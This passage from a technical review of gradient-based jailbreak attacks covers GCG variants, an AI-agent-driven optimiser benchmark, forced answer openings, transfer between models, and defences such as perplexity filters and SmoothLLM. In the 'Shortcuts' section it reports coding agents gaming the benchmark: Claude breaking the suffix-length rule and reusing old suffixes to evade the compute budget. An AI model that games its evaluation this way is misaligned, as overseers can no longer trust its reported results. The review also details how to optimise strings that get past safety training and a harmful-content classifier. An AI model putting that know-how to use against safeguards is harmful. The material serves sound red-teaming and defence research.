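The estimate is rough. Half of the 4N for a backward pass goes to computing gradients with respect to the model's parameters, which an attack does not need. A program that skips them would need only about 6N operations per token for each mixture step instead of 8N, so the estimate may overstate the compute used by searches over mixtures by up to a third. It also ignores running time. A processor handles 512 candidates more efficiently in one batch than one after another, so random search could take much longer than GCG for the same number of operations.

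### What a predicted gradient can save

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* reports that GCG processes about 1.5 to 3 times as many requests per second when it predicts gradients instead of computing them. Both versions ran for 25 steps, and the modified search still measured the true loss of every candidate. The speedup is hard to explain if the gradient takes under 1% of the compute in a GCG step, because replacing it should then barely change the speed.

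The number of operations saved cannot explain a gain this large. With B candidates, an ordinary step takes 2B + 6 units of computation (one unit is N operations per token), and a step that gets its gradient without extra computation takes 2B. The ratio reaches 1.5 only when B is as low as 6. The test used the default number of candidates from an existing GCG implementation, usually 512, but this seems inconsistent with the reported speed. On Llama-2-7B, 0.2 requests per second at 25 steps each is five steps per second. Evaluating 512 candidates that often would exceed the peak speed of a single A100, even if the program recomputed only the suffix and the target. The search must therefore have used fewer candidates or several processors, and much of the gain probably comes from details of the implementation.

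Using predicted gradients barely changed the attack's success rate. According to HarmBench's judge, ordinary GCG succeeded on 49.4% of requests on Qwen2.5-3B, and the version with predicted gradients succeeded on 50.9%. On Llama-2-7B, the rates were 17.2% and 19.4%. We would expect this if the gradient only has to produce a reasonable shortlist of candidate tokens.

The reported attack speeds exclude the time needed to train the predictor first. For the HarmBench test, the researchers ran ordinary GCG on 80 other requests and collected 16,640 example strings with their true gradients. Those runs alone took as much compute as attacking 80 requests with GCG. If prediction halves the time per request, the time saved makes up for the training only after at least 160 more requests.

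### The random-target benchmark

*Claudini*'s targets were strings of ten tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. Each method optimised 15 input tokens, with no other text in the input, and had a budget of 10¹⁷ operations per target. The models were Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The table gives the average loss for some of the methods on targets not used to develop or tune them.

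| Method | Qwen-2.5 | Llama-2 | Gemma | Gemma-2 | Llama-3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG with LSGM | 4.05 | 3.41 | 4.38 | 2.15 | 2.15 | 3.23 |
| GCG with merged swaps | 6.58 | 3.56 | 4.23 | 1.87 | 3.17 | 3.88 |
| GCG with probe sampling | 6.68 | 4.12 | 4.82 | 1.92 | 2.96 | 4.10 |
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| PGD | 7.12 | 3.54 | 6.04 | 1.88 | 3.64 | 4.44 |
| ADC | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 | 4.47 |
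| MAGIC | 8.12 | 5.39 | 4.86 | 2.17 | 5.35 | 5.18 |
| LLS | 10.76 | 8.66 | 14.76 | 9.97 | 8.43 | 10.51 |

Two different methods have been called "I-GCG". *Claudini* uses the name for the method of Li, Guo and colleagues, which combines LSGM (weakening part of the gradient) with a second technique called LILA. Jia and colleagues used the same name when they introduced the merging of several swaps, which *Claudini* calls "MC-GCG".

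*Claudini* defines the loss as a sum over the target string, but these figures appear to be averages per target token. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of about 11.8 per token, averaged over the five vocabularies, and the weakest methods score near or above that level. GCG's average loss of 4.43 corresponds to a probability of about 1.2% for a typical target token, compared with 4% for LSGM. Both probabilities are far too low to force a string of ten tokens, so on most of these models the benchmark measures progress towards a target that the search does not reach.

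Gemma-2-2B is an exception. ADC reached a loss of 0.27 on it, which corresponds to a typical probability of 76% per token. This model has fewer than a third as many parameters as the others, so the same compute allows over three times as many steps. The extra steps can't be the whole explanation, because GCG had them too and only reached a loss of 1.78.

The averages for GCG, PGD and ADC differ by at most 0.04, which means little when standard deviations on a single model are typically between one and two. A loss of 12.34 on Gemma-7B raised Mask-GCG's average to 5.62. On the other four models it averaged 3.94, which is better than GCG's 4.28.

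Several improvements that had helped with jailbreaks had no effect here or made results worse. MAGIC, for example, did worse than GCG. The improved GCG of Sitawarin and colleagues averaged 6.83. Most of its advantage on Llama-2-7B had come from adding a space token to the target, and that gain isn't available when the target is random.

Most gradient-free methods did far worse. LLS, a genetic algorithm that recombines and mutates strings, averaged 10.51. BEAST averaged about 13.6, even though it could run several beam searches within the budget. It only considers tokens to which the model assigns high probability, which severely limits it when the target is a meaningless string. Random search can try any token, but it has to find good swaps by chance. With 15 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 480,000 possible single swaps at each step, more than the whole budget could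 test. GCG runs a similar number of tests, but its shortlists restrict them to swaps that are more likely to help.

### How much tuning matters

Published methods come with default settings, such as the number of candidates or the step size, which their developers chose for other tasks. *Claudini* tuned the settings of 25 methods with Optuna, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings to test. Each method had 100 trials on Qwen-2.5-7B.

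The best tuned method combined LSGM and LILA, and tuning cut its average loss from about 3.4 to 2.51. Tuning cut plain GCG's loss from 4.43 to 3.26, level with untuned LSGM. Researchers who compare their own well-tuned method with GCG's defaults could therefore report a gain of this size without having improved the algorithm. *Claudini* urges researchers to tune their baselines too.

Tuning can also make a method worse on other models. It cut ADC's loss on Qwen-2.5-7B from 8.62 to 5.24 but raised it on Llama-2-7B from 6.63 to 10.89, and ADC's average loss rose from 4.47 to 6.03. The tuned settings also overfitted the targets used for tuning. The best trial reached a loss of 1.41 on those targets, but the tuned LSGM and LILA combination had a loss of 2.24 on new targets for the same model.

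### Methods written by AI agents

In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 worked as a coding agent with access to the existing methods and their results. In each round it proposed a new algorithm, wrote the code, ran it on a few training targets and used the result to plan the next version. It completed 100 rounds, moving from Qwen-2.5-7B to Llama-2-7B and then to Gemma-7B when progress stalled. On Qwen-2.5-7B, it beat Optuna's best result in the sixth round, and version 82 reached a loss of 0.116, about a twelfth of Optuna's 1.41.

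On new targets, the agent's best method had an average loss of 1.85 over the five models, which corresponds to a typical probability of 16% per target token. The agent had one advantage over Optuna, because it developed its methods on three models and Optuna tuned on only one. But Optuna had far more trials, with 100 for each of 25 methods.

#### What the agents combined

The agent's most successful line of methods applied LSGM, a technique designed for GCG, to ADC. ADC averages the losses of its parallel searches, so adding more searches shrinks the gradient that each one receives. The agent also replaced this average with a sum, so the number of searches doesn't affect the size of each step.

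One of the strongest versions runs six searches instead of ADC's default of 16, so each search can run almost three times as long with the same compute. It also uses a milder form of LSGM, which multiplies part of the gradient by 0.85 instead of 0.5. A separate agent, based on the model Kimi K2.6, found the same combination, but with eight searches and a factor of 0.70. The combination is less likely to be a lucky find because two agents found it, although both may have drawn on the same collection of published methods.

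Most of the agent's versions changed only numerical settings, and many of the structural changes failed. Applying LSGM to PGD gave a loss of 8.66 on Qwen-2.5-7B, and rounding the mixtures to real tokens in the forward pass, as PEZ does, gave 11.9. The researchers saw little fundamentally new in the successful methods. They suggest the set-up may be partly responsible, because the agent must run a complete attack to test each idea, whereas a human researcher could examine an attack halfway through.

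#### No gain on Llama-2-7B

The agent's methods did not beat GCG on every model. On Llama-2-7B, the method with the best overall average had a loss of 4.17 and version 82 had 4.49, compared with 4.15 for plain GCG and 3.05 for tuned GCG. The agent developed its methods on three models, including Llama-2-7B, so unfamiliarity can't be the reason. ADC itself does badly on Llama-2-7B, and LSGM and better settings seem only to have made up for that weakness. On the other four models, the agent's best method averaged about 1.3 and GCG 4.5.

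The best method also changed with the task. In another run, the agent attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that screens messages for harmful content, using a fixed target string that makes it give a benign verdict without reasoning first. ADC was among the weaker starting points, with a loss of 5.06. The agent reached 1.84 by combining the momentum of Zhang and Wei with TAO-Attack's ranking by direction, each of which had a loss of about 4.2 alone. Gradually changing the sampling temperature lowered the loss to 1.19. Relaxation methods such as ADC are therefore not always the best basis for an attack, even when an agent does the tuning.

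#### Shortcuts

Some of the agents' progress came from copying the target into the input rather than from better search. An agent based on GPT-5.5 did this with a ten-token target and a 15-token input, leaving five tokens to make the model repeat it. The researchers had known that an instruction to repeat the target would solve the task, but none of the ordinary methods had found such an input. Copying is a legitimate way to force a string, but it defeats the purpose of a benchmark for optimisers and would not help if the target were longer than the input.

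In the GPT-OSS-Safeguard run, Claude began to exploit the scoring after about 95 experiments. It tried many random seeds, used a longer suffix than the rules allowed, and started new searches from suffixes that earlier runs had found. The training loss fell to 0.028, but these versions did not work well on new requests. Starting from an old suffix also evades the compute budget, because the compute used to find that suffix is not counted.

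Later researchers tried to close these gaps in advance. *Heads of Security* (2026) used the same kind of loop, driven by GPT-5.6-Sol, to attack a defended version of GPT-OSS-20B. The agent could rewrite the optimiser but could not change the random seed, suffix length, target, budget or success test. The budget was again 10¹⁷ operations per target behaviour, counting only the parameters active for each token, since GPT-OSS-20B uses only part of its network at a time.

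### What the benchmark leaves out

*Claudini* tests general-purpose optimisation, so it removed every jailbreak-specific advantage from the methods. It dropped the part of TAO-Attack's loss that penalises refusals. It weighted all target tokens equally in PGD, which had originally given the first one five times the weight of the others. SlotGCG was designed to insert tokens between the words of a request, but the benchmark has no request, so half of the method's 15 tokens became fixed random text and it inserted the rest into that text. This left SlotGCG with about half as many tokens to optimise as GCG had.

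The benchmark changed the original setup most for the random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues. The search had to force ten random tokens instead of one plausible token, without its handwritten prompt or a starting suffix that had already worked elsewhere.

When those parts are included, the order reverses. Boreiko and colleagues compared complete attacks on ten open models, all with a safety-oriented system prompt, and counted the operations each attack used. A judge decided whether each response was unsafe. Random search with its prompt succeeded on 89% of requests on average, GCG on 28% and BEAST on 10%. The gap was widest on the newer Llama models, such as Llama-3-8B, where random search succeeded on 95% of requests and GCG on 9%.

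This comparison does not show that random search is the better optimiser either, because much of its success came from a handwritten prompt that GCG did not have. Counting the search's operations also leaves out the effort of writing the prompt and finding the starting suffix. An attacker who can reuse both can ignore that effort, but in a comparison of algorithms it gives random search an advantage that the compute budget does not measure. Giving both methods the same prompt, starting suffix and target would separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the prompt and starting suffix.

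The number of target tokens matters as much as their plausibility. A vocabulary of 32,000 gives 32,000¹⁵ possible 15-token inputs. If their outputs were spread evenly, about 3 × 10²² inputs would produce any particular string of ten tokens, and about 10⁶³ would produce any particular first token. A search for a single token therefore has far more solutions to find. In the single-token test by Wang and colleagues, GCG forced a random token every time on Vicuna. Once every method succeeds, the useful comparison is how much compute each one needs, which can't be measured on a benchmark where most methods fail.

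Logit-based methods that need little compute may do well at that easier task. Counted the same way, the logit-gap search's roughly 26,000 forward passes on a 7-billion-parameter model with 25-token inputs would use about a tenth of the 10¹⁷ operations. But its scoring depends on lists of refusing and complying tokens, so it has no obvious equivalent for a random target.

*Claudini* excluded targets that change when retokenised but did not check the optimised tokens for the same problem, so some of the winning inputs might not work as typed text. The loop in *Heads of Security* avoids this by converting each suffix to text and rebuilding the whole prompt before testing it.

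Finally, the benchmark has no text between the optimised tokens and the target, so its results may not apply to prefixes. With 500 tokens of fixed text in between, 10¹⁷ operations would allow only about 26 steps of GCG, and searches over mixtures would slow down by the same factor. The ranking could easily change, because a method that improves quickly at the start would have an advantage over one that needs thousands of steps to narrow its mixtures down to real tokens.

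## Does a forced opening carry over to the rest of the answer and to other models?

On older models, a forced opening often leads to the answer an attacker wants. Newer models often produce the forced opening and then give an empty or harmless answer. Optimised strings carry over to related models much better than to unrelated ones. Measurements of both effects depend heavily on how many answers researchers sample and who judges them.

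### Why attackers aim at the opening

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. The paper calls this shallow safety alignment. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

In one experiment, researchers began the answers of base models, which have had no safety training, with a refusal. The Llama-2-7B base model normally gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests, as judged by GPT-4. When its answer already began with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2%. For the Gemma-7B base model, it fell from 85% to 1%. People rarely apologise and then comply, so a base model has already learned how a refusal continues. Safety training can therefore prevent harmful answers just by making a refusing opening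 likely.

In the reverse experiment, which started the answer with harmful tokens, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to give a harmful answer to 42% of requests after five such tokens and 57% after 40. The chat model and its base model also assigned far more different probabilities to the first few tokens of a harmful answer than to later ones.

If h₁ is the opening of a harmful answer, the probability of the whole answer is

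p(answer) = p(h₁) × p(rest | h₁)

Suppose the opening has a probability of 0.0001 and the rest of the answer follows it with a probability of 0.9. The full answer then has a probability of 0.00009, so the model looks safe. If an attack raises the probability of the opening to 0.9 and leaves the second probability unchanged, the probability of the full answer rises to 0.81.

Qi and colleagues blame the training data, because human writers rarely produce examples that start to answer a harmful request and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores answers that the model writes itself, so a model that always opens with a refusal gets no penalty for what it would write after a different opening. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) also traces the problem to a model's tendency to continue consistently with the text so far.

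The model's activations continue to reflect whether its answer is harmful as it writes. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the template tokens that open an assistant's turn into the middle of answers. The activations at these tokens distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones, and more clearly the longer the answer was.

### What later training has changed

Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 examples in which the model refuses. Half the time, the refusal comes after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. After this training, the success rate of a five-token harmful opening fell from 42% to 3%. GCG remained more effective, though its success rate on AdvBench fell from 66% to 19%. GCG's remaining success fits the blocking experiments on Gemma-2-2B, which showed that a suffix does more than force the opening.

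Other training methods also affect later parts of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 almost three times as strongly as standard preference training did. With the method in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), harmful openings still succeeded 44.5% of the time, compared with about 70% for earlier methods.

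*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models' alignment as shallow. Its training makes a model assess the request and commit to a decision before replying, and has its largest effect around the decision token. Overwriting that token could make the reply either safer or less safe. An attacker who could force that token might therefore still gain a lot, although the training also made the reply itself harder to corrupt.

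### Models that reason first

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested whether reasoning before answering helps a model recover from a bad start. They used four open-weight models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. From the activations at the first reasoning token, a simple classifier could already predict whether the model would refuse. Given one refusal and one compliant answer, it ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time.

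The researchers also cut the reasoning off after 20% of its length and sampled eight final answers from that point. The answers nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. Turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts, and it made no model both safer on harmful requests and more helpful on harmless ones.

Forcing the first reasoning token may still not decide the outcome. A classifier given only the text of that token did little better than chance, perhaps because most reasoning starts with the same few words. The predictive signal appears in the activations near the end of the prompt. An optimised prefix could change this signal without changing the first visible word.

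The end of the reasoning may matter too. According to *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), some poorly aligned reasoning models show signs of refusal throughout their reasoning, but these signs weaken sharply at the template tokens that end the reasoning.

### What follows a forced opening

A prefix might force the model to start its reply to the question about the sky with "Maple", and the full reply might be "Maple leaves are red, but yes, the sky is blue." The search has then succeeded, because it only targets the first token, but the substance of the answer hasn't changed.

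Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, found that jailbreaks often force the opening without getting a useful answer. They ran 800 GCG attacks on four models and read the responses, counting only complete, realistic and relevant answers as successes. For example, one model failed this test by giving gardening advice in response to a request about planting a bomb. About 90% of the attacks failed on each model. Llama-2 mostly refused outright. Gemma-2 rarely refused, but it usually stopped after the opening or wrote something useless.

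A better optimiser would not have solved this. Strings with a lower loss led to fewer refusals, but more of the answers were incomplete or off the point, and over 80% of attacks still failed. Failure rates stayed high even when the researchers wrote the target opening into the answer themselves, which is equivalent to a loss of zero.

Checking answers against a list of refusal phrases misses these failures. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared this method with GPT-4o's judgement of the same attacks.

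| Model | Requests | No refusal phrase | Harmful according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AdvBench | 93.3% | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Coding | 92.7% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AdvBench | 68.7% | 39.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Coding | 80.6% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | AdvBench | not reported | 4.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Coding | not reported | 12.3% |

The phrase list was useless for GPT-OSS-20B because the model's reasoning rarely contains stock refusals. Phrase lists can also misclassify a harmful answer as a refusal. Li and colleagues, who attacked models through the embeddings of the request's own words, point out that such an answer may happen to contain a listed phrase.

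Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models resist GCG better. Their evidence is weak because the three models also differ in developer and safety training, and only GPT-OSS-20B reasons before answering. The searches were also short, and larger models may need longer ones. Each search ran for 200 steps of 100 candidates, less than a tenth of the total in Zou and colleagues' default run.

### Choosing a better opening

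Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to choose the opening separately for each model. They have models without safety training write many candidate openings, then select those that meet two criteria:

- When the opening is already in place, the target model usually continues with a complete and harmful answer.
- The target model already gives the opening a fairly high probability, so a search can force it more easily.

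Even a small change to the forced opening can help. On Llama-3, which is much more likely to begin with "Here" than with "Sure", replacing "Sure, here" with "Here" lowered the loss and raised the success rate.

The search can also aim at several openings at once, by minimising

L = −log Σ p(opening)

where the sum runs over the chosen openings. If three different openings have a probability of 20% each, the loss is −log 0.6, or 0.51. A search for just one of them would report a loss of 1.61, although the model already starts in an acceptable way 60% of the time.

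*AdvPrefix* reports in its abstract that the new openings raised GCG's success rate on Llama-3 from 14% to 80%, but its introduction attributes a smaller increase, from 16% to 70%, to the openings alone. To reach 80%, the search also had to optimise the whole prompt instead of just a suffix. The judge was a version of Llama-3.1-70B instructed to reject incomplete and unrealistic answers. The large gain suggests that Llama-3's safety training had not covered these openings well.

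### Scoring the whole answer

An attack can also dispense with a fixed target. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* maximises the expected score that a judge gives to the model's answers. At each step, the attack collects up to four answers, including the greedy one and a random sample, and the judge scores each from 0 to 1. The weight of answer i is its score minus the average score of the others:

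wᵢ = Rᵢ − mean(Rⱼ, j ≠ i)

If three answers score 1, 0 and 0, their weights are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The search looks for tokens that make the first answer more likely and the other two less likely. The actual method adjusts the weights slightly so that they aren't all zero when every answer gets the same score.

With this objective, GCG's success rate rose from 35% to 73% on Llama-3-8B and from 32% to 56% on Llama-2-7B, according to HarmBench's classifier. That classifier also provided the scores during the search, so some of the gain could come from answers it wrongly counts as successes. PGD used a different classifier during the search, and its success rate still rose from 54% to 84% on Gemma 1.1 7B, though only from 17% to 22% on Llama-2-7B.

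Most of the benefit seems to come from choosing better among candidates rather than from better gradients. On Llama-3-8B, using the new objective to choose among random token swaps worked much better than ordinary GCG.

### One answer or fifty

Most of these tests use greedy decoding, but chat services usually sample. Suppose each of the five tokens in an opening has a probability of 90%, given the tokens before it. Greedy decoding produces the opening every time, while sampling at temperature 1 produces it 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the time. For the whole opening to have a probability of 90%, each token would need about 98%.

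Sampling also gives an attacker more chances. If one answer is harmful with probability p, at least one of n answers is harmful with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 5% and n = 50, this is 92%. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, measured the effect on 100 requests after 250 steps of GCG, with the StrongReject benchmark's classifier as the judge.

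| Model | One answer | Fifty answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to recover from harmful openings | 4% | 52% |

Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 with one answer per request, but less safe with fifty. The last row shows results for the recovery training of Qi and colleagues, which was much less effective against repeated attempts. If each answer had a 4% chance of success on every request, at least one of fifty answers would succeed for 87% of requests. The actual figure was 52%, which suggests that the model resisted some requests almost completely and others only weakly.

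When an attack is tested with repeated sampling, the baseline should be repeated sampling without the suffix. On Llama 3.1 8B, sampling fifty answers per request without a suffix succeeded on 46% of requests, so GCG added about 33 percentage points. Sampling also takes little computation, since a single GCG step took as much as generating about 92 answers of 256 tokens.

Beyer and colleagues found that GCG mainly reduced refusals. The answers that weren't refusals did not become more harmful as the search went on. The same was true of the REINFORCE version, even though it is meant to reward harmful content directly.

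They therefore tried an objective that doesn't force any token and instead spreads the probability of the first token over as many options as possible. On Llama 3.1 8B with fifty answers, this succeeded on 64% of requests after five steps, compared with 46% for the usual target. After 250 steps, the figures were 84% and 79%. With only one answer, however, it succeeded on 29%, compared with 37% for the usual target. Forcing a chosen opening is therefore most useful to an attacker who has only one attempt.

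### Errors by judges and differences between runs

More answers also give a judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers will flag at least one of fifty harmless answers 64% of the time.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with people on 6,642 responses to harmful requests. StrongReject's classifier had flagged all of them as harmful, but people judged only 1,437 harmful. On a balanced subset, the accuracy of four other judges often fell close to chance. These results overstate how unreliable judges are in ordinary use, because the sample left out responses that StrongReject's classifier had rated safe, including most plain refusals, which are easy to judge. But measuring whether an attack has worked depends on judging the difficult cases correctly.

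Agreement was better on other responses in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), where HarmBench's classifier matched human labels 82% of the time on one set and 90% on another. But Zhu and colleagues found that common judges could give a success rate of nearly 40% on Gemma-2 when the true rate was 10%. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) recommends judging complete responses and reporting the results of several judges.

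The search is also random. *The Great Pretender* (2026) stresses the need for repeated runs and uses a statistical method, SABER, that can estimate the success rate for many attempts from a smaller number, such as 1,000 from 100. SABER avoids the error of treating every request as equally vulnerable by assuming that the success probability varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1.

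### Transfer to other models

In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that suffixes optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco models also worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the search and tested the suffixes on 13 open models. They used the safety classifier Llama-Guard to measure how much each suffix raised the rate of harmful answers. The average increase was zero on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and one of the Starling models.

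Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. Their results contradict the claim that such suffixes work universally, but not the original measurements. Suffixes optimised on Vicuna may have worked on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT.

Transfer was worst to models trained with human or AI preferences. Suffixes found on Llama-2-7B-Chat did not work on the 13B version, nor did suffixes found on the 13B version work on the 7B. But the 13B suffixes raised the rate of harmful answers by only four percentage points even on the 13B model itself, so their failure on the 7B model is weak evidence about transfer.

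Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied when transfer happens, using 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four models. A suffix was more likely to work on a new request if it moved the model's activations further against the refusal direction. They call this distance the suffix push:

push = r · a(request) − r · a(request + suffix)

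where r is the refusal direction and a is the activation at the last token. If the suffix lowers the activation along r from 3 to 1, the push is 2. Requests that activated the refusal direction less to begin with were also easier targets. Similarity in meaning between the old request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation in success.

A low loss does not guarantee that a suffix will transfer to new requests. In *AnchorRep* (2026), suffixes with a final loss of at least 1.5 worked on 71% of new requests, compared with an average of 51% for all suffixes. *AnchorRep* attributes this to long searches overfitting to one request. But the test used only 15 suffixes from five models, and the high losses may have come from models that were easier to jailbreak.

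*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) has the most useful recent figures, because it used a program to check whether the agent had carried out the attacker's task. In a test on Qwen3-4B, GCG succeeded about 14% of the time when it optimised 15 tokens before the injected instruction and 15 after it, compared with 8% for 30 tokens before and 3% for 30 tokens after. The researchers then took strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on other models.

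| Model | Strings for one task | Strings for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

Strings optimised for many tasks kept more of their effect within the Qwen family, which is consistent with narrow searches overfitting. Some of the success may come from the instruction itself, since plain instructions without optimised tokens worked about 20% to 25% of the time in two of the four task areas on Qwen3-4B. The success rate on GPT-5 is low partly because that model is hard to attack. Even a method that optimised readable injections directly against it succeeded on less than 5% of attempts.

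### Prefixes that identify related models

Transfer is hard to test with jailbreaks because models differ in how readily they refuse. In *Model Correlation Detection via Random Selection Probing*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a harmless task instead to test whether one model is a fine-tuned version of another. They ask a model to pick a random letter from a to z and optimise a prefix to make it pick a particular one.

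A prefix such as "output letter c" would work on almost any model and reveal nothing about their relationship. The search therefore maximises

P_reference(target) − P_unrelated(target)

where each P is the target letter's share of the probability that the model gives to all 26 letters. The search uses GCG if gradients are available, and random word changes if only logits are. The researchers then try many such prefixes on the model under investigation and count how often it picks the target letter.

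With 100 prefixes, an unrelated model should pick the target about four times by chance. Twelve hits would have a probability of about one in 2,000, so they would be strong evidence that the models are related. But the prefixes would still fail as an attack 88% of the time, so a small p-value does not imply a high success rate.

The prefixes carried over to fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-4-mini, with all p-values below 0.05. Prefixes found on Llama-3-8B also affected Llama-3.1-8B, with p-values of 10⁻⁹ or less. The prefixes don't transfer to unrelated models partly because the search penalises any prefix that works on an unrelated model. The search does not reward transfer to related models, however, so the prefixes must exploit features that survive fine-tuning. The evidence of transfer was strongest after fine-tuning on maths problems and weaker after fine-tuning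 on general instructions, perhaps because general instructions change more of how a model responds to an ordinary request.

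## Which defences stop these attacks?

No known defence stops every optimised string. Filters that detect gibberish block ordinary GCG strings with little computation, but they miss readable ones. Training a model to rank instructions by their source has worked best against true adversarial prefixes. However, most published defences have failed once attackers optimised against them directly.

### Filtering improbable text

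A perplexity filter rejects a message if its text is too improbable according to a language model. Li and Liu tested a published filter, with a perplexity limit of 1,000, on the GCG suffixes, logit-gap suffixes and random strings they had compared on 13 models. With eight tries per request, the filter cut the success rate of GCG suffixes from 64.7% to 1.0%, but the rate for logit-gap suffixes fell only from 76.9% to 76.0%, and the rate for random strings from 54.4% to 52.7%. The typical perplexity was about 30,000 for a GCG suffix, 871 for random characters and 23 for a logit-gap suffix.

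The filter scores the whole message, so ordinary words can lower the score of a message that contains strange ones. Suppose a request has 20 tokens with a mean cross-entropy of 3, and a prefix adds 20 tokens with a mean of 10. The prefix alone has a perplexity of about 22,000. The whole message has a mean of 6.5 and a perplexity of 665, so it passes. This dilution may be one reason results vary. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *SelfGrader* that a perplexity filter let through 62% of GCG prompts aimed at Llama-3-8B.

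Boreiko and colleagues reduce this dilution by sliding an eight-token window along the text. They also replace the language model with counts of neighbouring token pairs in a trillion tokens of text. The probability of token w after token v is

P(w | v) = count(v, w) / count(v)

with a small correction for pairs that never occur. A message passes if its windows stay below a perplexity of 38,276, a limit that 99.9% of ordinary text meets. The counts do not depend on the target model, and anyone can look up which pair caused a rejection. The researchers use the limit mainly as a rule for comparing attacks, in which a string counts only if it passes.

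Strings from ordinary GCG and random search almost never pass the rule. But when new strings were optimised under the rule, GCG still succeeded on 24% of requests on average, compared with 28% without it. Random search with its handwritten prompt succeeded on 82%, compared with 89%. Success was measured with HarmBench's classifier.

A stricter limit blocks more attacks but also more harmless messages. With a limit that 95% of ordinary text meets, it was difficult to get random search above a 25% success rate on Llama-2-7B. But a service that receives a million harmless messages a day would reject about 50,000 of them, compared with 1,000 under the lenient limit. Even the lenient limit works badly in some languages, because the counts come from mostly English text. It rejected 0.3% of a set of English requests, 29.0% of their German translations, 68.7% of the Finnish ones and none of the Chinese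 ones.

### Changing the input at random

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, took advantage of how easily optimised strings break. Their defence has four steps:

1. Make N copies of the message and change a small share of the characters in each copy at random.
2. Have the model answer every copy.
3. Have a judge decide which answers are jailbreaks.
4. If more than half are jailbreaks, return one of those at random. Otherwise, return one of the other answers.

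One defence is to change characters throughout the message, which can be done without knowing whether the optimised tokens are at the start or the end. Changing 10% of a GCG suffix's characters could reduce its success rate to below 1%. One changed letter can make the tokeniser split a word differently, so the model receives several tokens that were not tested during the search. An ordinary request usually still works with a few typing errors because its meaning does not depend on the exact tokens.

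Voting makes a fairly reliable effect more reliable. If each copy independently avoids the jailbreak with probability α, the defence succeeds with probability

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies, an α of 80% gives a 99.4% chance of a safe result, and an α of 60% gives 83%. If α is only 40%, voting makes matters worse and the chance falls to 37%.

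Robey and colleagues derived a guarantee by assuming that an attack always fails once k or more characters of the suffix have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that this rarely holds. The success rate of GCG suffixes on Llama-2-7B fell steadily as more characters changed, but it levelled off above zero. For one kind of random change, they fitted the curve

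success rate = 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

which gives 4.4% after six changes. Their version of the guarantee therefore allows a small probability ε that an attack survives k or more changes.

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's example, a 240-character prompt includes a 100-character suffix, and the defence changes 24 characters in each copy. At least six of the changes fall in the suffix about 98% of the time, so with ε = 5%, α is at least about 93%. They suggest ten copies, but by the formula two would give a 99% chance of a safe result, since a tie counts as safe.

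That calculation is too optimistic if some strings survive random changes much more often than others. If every string survives 5% of changes, voting stops nearly all of them. But the average survival rate could also be 5% because 5% of strings survive almost any change, and voting would not stop those. The guarantee also assumes that attackers do not adapt their strings to the defence.

Processing the extra copies takes more computation, and ordinary users receive an answer to a damaged version of their question. Changing a single digit can change the answer to a maths problem. Robey and colleagues call the loss of normal performance modest but non-negligible, while *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) calls the trade-off unfavourable and proposes changes that preserve the meaning instead.

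### Training on attacks

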